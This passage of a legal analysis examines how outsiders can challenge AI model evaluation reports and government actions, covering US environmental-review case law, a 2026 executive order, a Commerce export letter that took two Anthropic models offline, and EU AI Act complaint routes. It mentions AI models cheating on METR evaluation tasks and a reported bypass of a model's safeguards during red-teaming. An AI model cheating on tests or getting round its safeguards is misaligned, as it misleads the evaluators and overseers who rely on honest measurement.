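Annulment and incidental challenges concern whether the report was lawful, while a duty to supplement concerns what people have learned since. The leading American case on that duty is the Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), about the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon.

The Army Corps of Engineers finished an environmental impact statement for the dam in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. The supplement predicted that the dam would have no major effect on fish production, though muddier water might sometimes spoil the fishing. Four Oregon groups sued in 1985, relying on two newer documents. One was an internal memorandum by two state biologists, who thought the dam would harm fishing downstream. The other was a soil survey whose maps might indicate muddier water than the Corps had predicted. An appeals court held that the Corps should have written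 a second supplement.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed about this dam but confirmed that agencies have a duty to supplement their statements. An agency must do so if major federal action remains and new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly in a way, or to an extent, that the agency has not already considered. The Court reasoned that the statute exists to prevent uninformed decisions, so an agency cannot stop considering environmental effects merely because it has given a first approval.

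The Court also warned that if every new fact required a supplement, an agency would always be waiting for updated information, only to find it outdated by the time it made a decision. The Court held that the Corps had done enough by examining the biologists' memorandum and hiring two independent experts, who found significant faults in the study behind the memorandum.

The Court based the duty partly on rules of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The council removed all of its environmental review rules in April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The duty probably survives, because the Court also derived it from the purpose of the statute.

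The first condition, that some government action remains, matters most for AI. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to supplement its assessment of a land-use plan it had already approved, because the approval completed the action. If a regulator certifies an evaluation report and has no further part in the release, a court could likewise find that the certification completed the regulator's action, so the report would not have to be updated.

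*Wells* offers another way to take account of information that emerges late. The European Court of Justice held that when a procedure has several stages, authorities must assess a project's effects at the main decision, unless they could not have identified those effects until a later stage. A hacking ability that appears only after further training would fit that exception well, provided the law includes a later stage.

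### Reports on models that keep changing

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported that a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model, had completed the attack in 6 of 10. Anyone relying on the April figure would have had a fair description of an already outdated version.

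The Oregon groups relied on a memorandum written more than four years after the Corps's supplement. The AI figures doubled in about a month. A report can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because testers find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The Mythos result might not count as significant new information, because ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions actually succeeded 45% of the time, their scores would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. A regulator could reasonably attribute the change to chance. An outsider could reply that further training was likely to improve the model, and that another hundred attempts would settle the question and cost little compared with a lawsuit.

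Suppose a regulator certifies an evaluation report on 1 March, and the report gives a success rate of 3 in 10 on a simulated network attack. Outsiders have until 12 April to challenge the certificate. In late April the developer trains the model further, then releases it on 20 May. A later test gives a success rate of 6 in 10. A hospital wants to object, and a court accepts that it has standing.

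If the hospital sued for annulment by 12 April, it could challenge only mistakes the regulator had made by 1 March, such as testing the wrong version. Courts generally judge a decision on the facts as they stood when the authority made it, so the April training cannot make the March certificate unlawful. If the court annulled the certificate over such a mistake, the release might lose its legal basis, depending on whether the law requires a valid certificate. From 13 April, the hospital can no longer sue for annulment. *Wells* might make a challenge possible again if the regulator had skipped a compulsory evaluation altogether and still had something to approve, such as the product's safeguards in mid-May.

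Whether the hospital can challenge the report as part of a case against a later decision depends on who decides on 20 May. If the regulator grants a licence that day, the hospital can challenge the licence. Under the rule in *TWD*, it probably could not use that case to raise mistakes in the report that it knew about in March and clearly could have sued over then. It could still argue that the regulator had licensed a version nobody had tested, because the regulator would have made that mistake in May, when it granted the licence.

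If the company releases the model without a licence, the release involves no public decision that the hospital could challenge. The hospital could then contest the certificate only in a claim for damages. If the model harmed the hospital and the developer cited the certificate in its defence, the hospital could argue that the certificate was invalid, although a court might answer that the hospital should have raised this by 12 April.

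Only the duty to supplement deals directly with the late April training. While a licence is pending, the hospital can send the regulator evidence that the model has changed and ask for new tests. If the regulator refuses, the hospital can challenge the refusal or the licence. Without a licence, the reasoning in *Marsh* is little help to the hospital, because the regulator finished its work on 1 March. The only deadline for a lawsuit had also passed before the training happened, and no court will review the release that followed.

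A legislature could avoid this by limiting a certificate to the version the regulator tested. Further training would then end the certificate's protection automatically, and nobody would have to argue about whether a change from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 was significant. But the rule would apply to even trivial changes, and the hospital would still have to find out about the training, which a developer has little reason to announce before launch day.

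### How far courts examine the science

Even if an outsider reaches court in time, the judges may not look closely at the tests. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Commission knew this was uncertain, but thought that more cautious assumptions elsewhere in its estimates made up for the risk.

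The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption. It repeated in *Marsh* that a court reviewing this kind of scientific determination "must generally be at its most deferential". An agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its qualified experts, even if the judges would have found the other side's experts more convincing. The reviewing court asks only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American standard for reviewing an agency's use of its discretion.

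In *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this deference to a report's scope, length and level of detail. Courts should not interfere with those choices as long as they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Three of the eight justices who took part agreed with the result but did not join the majority's opinion.

A challenger might object that an AI report examined a model but ignored the more dangerous tools that other companies would build with it. The regulator could reply that those tools are like the oil wells at the end of the railway in *Seven County*, since other people would make them and other agencies might regulate them. This argument would be weaker if the AI statute told the regulator to consider misuse by third parties, since *Seven County* interpreted an environmental statute that requires agencies to study the proposed action itself.

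Lower courts have mostly followed the Supreme Court. ACOEL, the American College of Environmental Lawyers, quotes a federal appeals court that said in 2025 that the era of "searching" environmental review was over, or should be. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that courts have applied the same principles to the shorter assessments that agencies write for less harmful projects. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, again described the courts' role as modest. According to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, agencies won outright in 12 cases about full impact statements in 2025 and won in part in 2.

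Challengers still win sometimes. Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County* describes a case in which a court annulled a Forest Service plan. The agency had made findings about how protective the plan was before deciding where the temporary roads would go. An AI regulator would be open to the same criticism if it found a model's safeguards adequate before the developer had chosen them. A judge can see this kind of gap without understanding the science.

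An evaluation result can depend heavily on one technical choice. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because of how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures.

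If a law restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a regulator that chose the lowest figure would clear GPT-5.6 Sol, and one that chose either of the others would restrict it. A safety group could argue that a model's ability to cheat on a test makes it more worrying. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a task does not show an ability to do it. Both arguments are reasonable, so an American court would probably uphold either choice if the regulator had explained it.

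The challenger would do better to attack how the regulator made its choice. If the regulator published 11.3 hours and never mentioned the other figures, it would struggle to show that it had considered the problem. If it had counted a rival's cheating as success, it would have to explain the difference in treatment. In *Marsh*, the Court warned judges not to defer automatically and told them to check the record for a reasoned decision.

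A challenger might also argue that the scoring rule is a question of law. American courts interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. If the statute covers models "able to complete" a 40-hour task, a court might decide for itself whether cheating counts as completing it. The Oregon groups made a similar argument in *Marsh*, claiming that the meaning of "significant" was a legal question. They lost because the dispute was actually over facts about fish and muddy water. The argument has a better chance if both sides accept the test results and disagree only about what the statute means.

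European courts are also cautious about overturning complex technical assessments. They generally look for a manifest error and check that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion. METR's three figures would pose much the same problem for them.

### What a court can order

An outsider who wins still needs a useful remedy. The Congressional Research Service lists four that American courts use in environmental cases: declaring that the agency acted unlawfully, returning the decision for reconsideration (*remand*), annulling all or part of it (*vacatur*) and issuing an injunction. Vacatur is the ordinary remedy, and courts often use it when a procedural breach casts serious doubt on the decision. Injunctions are less common, and the judge must weigh the harm, both sides' interests and the public interest.

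Sending the report back while leaving the release in force works well for mistakes the regulator can fix quickly, such as a misconfigured test, and it avoids disrupting customers who already depend on the model. But the outsider may gain very little, because the regulator can rerun the test and reach the same conclusion with better reasons.

Annulment puts more pressure on the regulator and the developer, and it can cause long delays. In *Seven County*, construction of the railway had still not begun in May 2025, more than three years after the Board approved it. A delay that long gives judges a legitimate reason to prefer a quick correction.

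How much annulment achieves also depends on how the company released the model. If customers use it through the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off, so a court order can end the exposure almost at once. But the developer may have published the *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. In that case, the court's order binds the parties to the case, and the developer cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

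A court order to stop work at Conygar Quarry would have ended the noise and dust. An order made after a model's weights are public can do less. It may stop the developer from offering the model, discourage law-abiding businesses from using it and prevent the developer from relying on the same report for its next version, but it will have no effect on a criminal who already has a copy.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, an outsider needs the release suspended before it happens, because publication cannot be reversed. This helps the outsider's case, since a court is more willing to act early when it could not repair the harm later. But the outsider must also show that the harm is likely, and before release the best evidence may be in files that only the developer and the regulator can read. In the dated example, the hospital would have needed an order before 20 May, quite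 possibly without knowing that the developer had chosen that date.

*Wells* allows compensation as an alternative to revocation. Compensation would still be available after publication, but only to someone who has already suffered a loss.

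## American government review of frontier models in 2026

The US government already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before release. In 2026 it added a broader voluntary review system, centered on classified tests of hacking ability, and has kept the rules secret. It also used a separate power, export control, to force two models off the market for more than two weeks. Outsiders had more to challenge in the shutdown than in the testing, because the government had issued an order.

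### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for developers.

Section 3(a) begins with *classified benchmarking*, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. Choosing the tests does not change anyone's legal position, so a court would almost certainly refuse to review the choice. Officials may share results with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but outsiders have no right to see them.

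The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, then determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. This step looks most like the wetlands finding in *Hawkes*. The NSA is an agency, so a challenger would not face the problem in *Franklin*, where the President made the final decision. But the order attaches no legal duty to the designation, and a developer can lawfully release a covered model the next day. The designation would therefore fail the second half of the *Bennett* test. If Commerce required an export licence for every covered model, the developer could challenge the designation, and a customer who lost access might also be able to.

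Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Because developers give access voluntarily, there is no order for them or anyone else to contest. A developer might have a claim if officials disclosed its trade secrets.

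The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. A business left off the list could suffer a concrete injury, because it loses early access to a tool that its rivals have. The Center for American Progress imagines the government accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The Democrats would have an obvious injury and a serious constitutional complaint. But because a company may choose its own customers, they would first have to prove that officials kept them off the list, and a joint decision made in private leaves little evidence of who excluded them.

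The order also contains two disclaimers. Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c) says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a customer cannot sue officials for ignoring section 3(c). But section 5(c) cannot remove statutory or constitutional rights, and section 3(c) does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. Just Security, another legal website, argues that the President could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without statutory authority, in which case section 3(c) gave up very little presidential power.

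The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but suggests a public screening test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them. An outsider would need the framework's text to argue that it is compulsory in practice. The campaign group Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain government records.

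### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic announced the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, the company, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

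At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The British institute lost access while it was still testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion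 LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, and does not publish them. Outsiders could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

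On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

The pre-release tests gave Anthropic no legal protection, such as the five-year protection in *Hawkes*, even though the government had taken part in them. Three days after the launch, Commerce acted on a different assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He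 also said the technical assessment happened elsewhere in Commerce, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, which had more information than its customers, says the government gave it only verbal evidence, though the company did review a report it believed was the basis for the order.

### Whether access is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce gave for the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground fit the letter poorly, because the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the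 models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Lawyers also disputed whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives technology, but a customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code.

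BIS's past positions favour the customer. It said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated the remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks it now.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, by putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. The rival then gets much of the value of the technology without seeing it, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with working back to source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this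 with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. Professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to build a controlled item. But Commerce's letter named the two models and identified no such answers.

Commerce has the weaker argument if a judge simply looks for the best reading of the law. But an outsider may never get a judge to do that, because Congress excluded ordinary judicial review.

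### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It built its platform on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main sanctions statute and the APA. Legion asked the court to annul the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic took no part in the case.

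Legion had a good claim to standing for a company that the order did not address. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, arguing that a software company cannot win back the ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. The government could have answered that Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans too, but Legion anticipated this. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes its reply that Anthropic had obeyed "under threat of enforcement consequences". In any case, the Canadian developers were among the people the letter was meant to exclude. Annulling the order would probably have helped Legion, since Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to restore access as soon as possible.

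On 9 June, a person who feared Fable 5 and wanted it off the market had no government order to annul, because Anthropic had released the model on its own authority. People who wanted the model back could, at least in principle, seek review of the controls on it.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question and the dispute over exports undecided.

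### What the export statute leaves open

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including the chapter on judicial review and the duty to consult the public before making a rule. Congress had a sensible reason, since export controls often have to take effect before a court could decide a lawsuit and may rest on intelligence that officials cannot disclose. Legion's APA claim would therefore probably have failed even if the order had stayed in force.

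Even when a statute limits judicial review, a court will normally hear a constitutional claim, because judges do not read a statute as excluding such claims unless Congress says so clearly. A challenger can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside its legal powers. FedEx made both arguments after the Commerce Department held parcel carriers responsible for shipments they did not know were illegal. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the company in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020), and an appeals court rejected its ultra vires argument in 2022.

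An ultra vires claim is much harder to win than an ordinary one. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. In *NRC v. Texas*, the nuclear-waste case, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a desperate last-second pass in American football. It would not have been enough for Legion to show that "export" is an unnatural word for answering a customer's question. BIS's advisory opinions would not have been enough either, because an agency can change its position without breaking a statute.

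A procedural argument might have served Legion better. The section that Commerce cited allows interim controls on technologies identified through an interagency process, which the statute requires to include public comment. If nobody had put AI models through that process, Legion could have pointed to a clear statutory step that Commerce had skipped. The government would have replied that its second ground, the military-intelligence regulation, has no such requirement.

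Time was another obstacle. The order lasted 18 days, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, and Commerce withdrew the order long before that deadline. Courts treat a case as *moot* when a ruling can no longer make any practical difference to the parties. An injunction against a withdrawn order would have no effect, and the APA does not provide for damages.

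A court may still hear a challenge to an order that has ended if such orders are too short to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face another. A defendant that stops its conduct during a lawsuit must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again before the case is dismissed as moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court held that his case could continue because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

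Legion could have relied on *Fikre*. Lutnick's notice, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, tied the withdrawal to the risks "now presented" by the two models, so the government could take a different view later. In July, Kessler warned in Congress that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" against developers that bypass the voluntary process. That is decent evidence that the government might impose such restrictions again. But Legion would have had to show a real prospect that the next letter would affect it, and a small company whose product is working again has little reason to pay lawyers to establish a principle.

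### The developer as plaintiff

Anthropic was already suing the government over another matter. In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded a contract that let it use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 the President told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

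The department relied on two statutes with different routes to court, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. It won the California case on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. It also held that the designation broke the governing statute and was arbitrary and capricious.

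In that ruling, the court treated Hegseth's contractor ban as final agency action even though he had announced it in a post on X. An instruction can therefore be reviewable without looking like a formal order, if it tells people what they must do. As Mondaq notes, the government conceded that no statute supported the ban. The case also forced the government to produce its file. The whole official rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It relied on the assumption that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later backed away from. Anthropic won on nearly everything except its ultra vires claim.

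The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears petitions under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need to manage its technology during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the statute before them did not require any bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department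 work, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court was deciding whether the public could use a model, but the cases are still a useful comparison with Legion's. The government had named Anthropic, so the company could easily show standing. The designation stayed in force, so the disputes did not become moot, and Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once. Within seven months it had two full rulings on whether the government had acted lawfully, while Legion got none.

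Anthropic complied with the June letter, objected in public and negotiated. It did not sue, at least before Commerce withdrew the letter. That was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted its product back quickly, and it worked in 18 days. But a developer that settles privately also ends the matter for its customers, who do not know what it promised in return.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

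The administration and the order itself both describe the system as voluntary. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement and sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed it. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

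Critics on both the right and the left think the description is false. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion from the sequence of events. On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a general launch.

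The critics better describe how developers are likely to behave. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will think hard before refusing a request from the same officials. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also observes that a government benchmark for dangerous models is the foundation a compulsory regime would need. Even so, the administration may be right about the law. For the reasons that defeated Massachusetts in *Franklin*, a request is not a reviewable act merely because nobody dares to refuse it.

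A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 might have brought a First Amendment claim instead. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress someone else's speech, even without a formal order. It remains uncertain whether supplying a model's answers counts as speech for this purpose. The customer would also have needed standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who said that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts lacked standing because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, would cause future removals. Causation would have been much easier to prove for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI openly said it was acting at the government's request. But the restriction lasted only 12 days, even less than the ban on Fable.

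The administration moved further towards self-regulation in the autumn. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that includes having an external auditor and a supervising board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories did not support turning these steps into law immediately. An auditor's report under the accord would be private, and outsiders could challenge it no more easily than a system card.

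On 4 October the President announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others, including Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is supposed to hear from consumers and public interest groups, so outsiders could argue for a published framework or a right of appeal. A court would be unlikely to review the report, since it would only advise the President. But he could base an order on it, and somebody could challenge that order.

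## What outsiders can contest under the EU AI Act and American state laws

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, which no American federal law does. Developers do not need a licence before release. They assess their own models and report to the European Commission, which can investigate and intervene. Outsiders can complain to public authorities, but few can complain about the model itself, and the EU courts will rarely help somebody who thinks the Commission has done too little.

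### The European model report

The strictest rules cover *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

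A developer that signs the Code must write a *Model Report*, which comes close to a full release record. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these models, requires the report to describe each version on offer and give all test results that bear on systemic risk. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that explanation, and how it decided to proceed.

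The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must submit it by the time it first supplies the model in the EU. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The Office might first see the detailed test results three weeks after customers started using the model. It does not approve the report at any point.

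An outsider has nothing to challenge in court at this stage, because the AI Office makes no decision when it receives the report. Most outsiders also cannot read the full report, even though it covers one of Europe's most closely regulated models. Signatories must publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

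The Code deals well with models that change. In the earlier example of a model retrained after its evaluation, a developer that had signed the Code would have to finish a new assessment and update its report before offering the new version, if the retraining had materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable. But the developer would have to send that update to the AI Office, and a hospital worried about the model might never learn that the developer had skipped it.

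### What the Commission can do

The Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the starting date for models on the market before August 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model for testing, including its weights, its source code and whatever access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Independent experts can run the tests on the Commission's behalf.

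If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The wording in *Article 93* of the Act is mild ("may request"), but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can also order *interim measures* that keep a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the American letter that took Fable 5 offline, but it has a published legal test. A developer could challenge such an order in the EU courts. It might also challenge the implementing regulation in the same case, by arguing that a power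 to "request" measures does not include an emergency ban.

The Commission can use the interim power before a launch, and developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. But the power may be less useful in practice, because the Commission may not have the Model Report until launch day. To act before then, it would need other evidence, which outsiders might provide.

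### Who may complain, and about what

| Outsider | Route | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Complaint about an AI system to a national market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office for the systems it supervises (Article 85) | Does not cover the duties of model developers |
| A company that builds on the model | Complaint to the Commission about the model developer (Article 89) | The Commission chooses whether to open proceedings |
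| The scientific panel | Alert to the AI Office about a model (Article 90) | Needs a majority of the panel, and the Commission may still do nothing |
| An employee or other insider | Anonymous report to the AI Office | Gives the insider no say in what follows |

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a complainant under Article 85 needs no special interest in the matter, so a worried citizen who lacks standing almost everywhere else can at least use this route. Authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance work, according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 85* page.

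The Act's distinction between a model and a *system*, the product built around a model, limits what outsiders can contest. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around OpenAI's GPT models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the AI Office has exclusive charge of most systems whose developer also made the model, along with those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Anyone can therefore complain to the Office about ChatGPT. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties, so someone who thinks OpenAI tested the wrong version of a model cannot use the tool.

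That complaint is reserved for *downstream providers*, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information to assess the alleged breach. They must also give their names. As PPC Land notes, the model developer can see the file when it defends itself, so a small company would be accusing a supplier it depends on.

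The category of downstream provider may be wider than it looks. It arguably includes a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a model and runs it under its own name, or a hospital that does the same with a triage tool. Even a safety charity could put a simple chatbot on its website and claim to qualify. The Commission might regard that as a trick, much as the English judge did when the Good Law Project relied on the broad aims in its own constitution. But the Act's definition depends on what an organisation supplies, not on its motive. A bank without its own AI product would have no right to complain, even if a criminal had used the model to steal from it.

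The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority of the panel for an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* shows that both steps are discretionary, since the panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" then use its powers. An outsider with good evidence could write to the panel's members, but has no right to an alert. A developer would also struggle to sue over an alert because, like the anti-fraud information in *Tillack*, it leaves the next decision to another body.

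### When the Commission does nothing

If a software company complains that a developer tested an outdated version of its model and the Commission does not respond, EU law offers a remedy called the *action for failure to act*. The company first calls on the Commission to act, waits two months, and then has another two months to sue.

In *Star Fruit* (Case 247/87, 1989), a Belgian banana trader complained that France's rules on bananas broke EU law and tried to make the Commission take France to court. The Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to bring such a case, so individuals had no right to make it take a particular position. The Court dismissed the action without considering whether France had broken the law.

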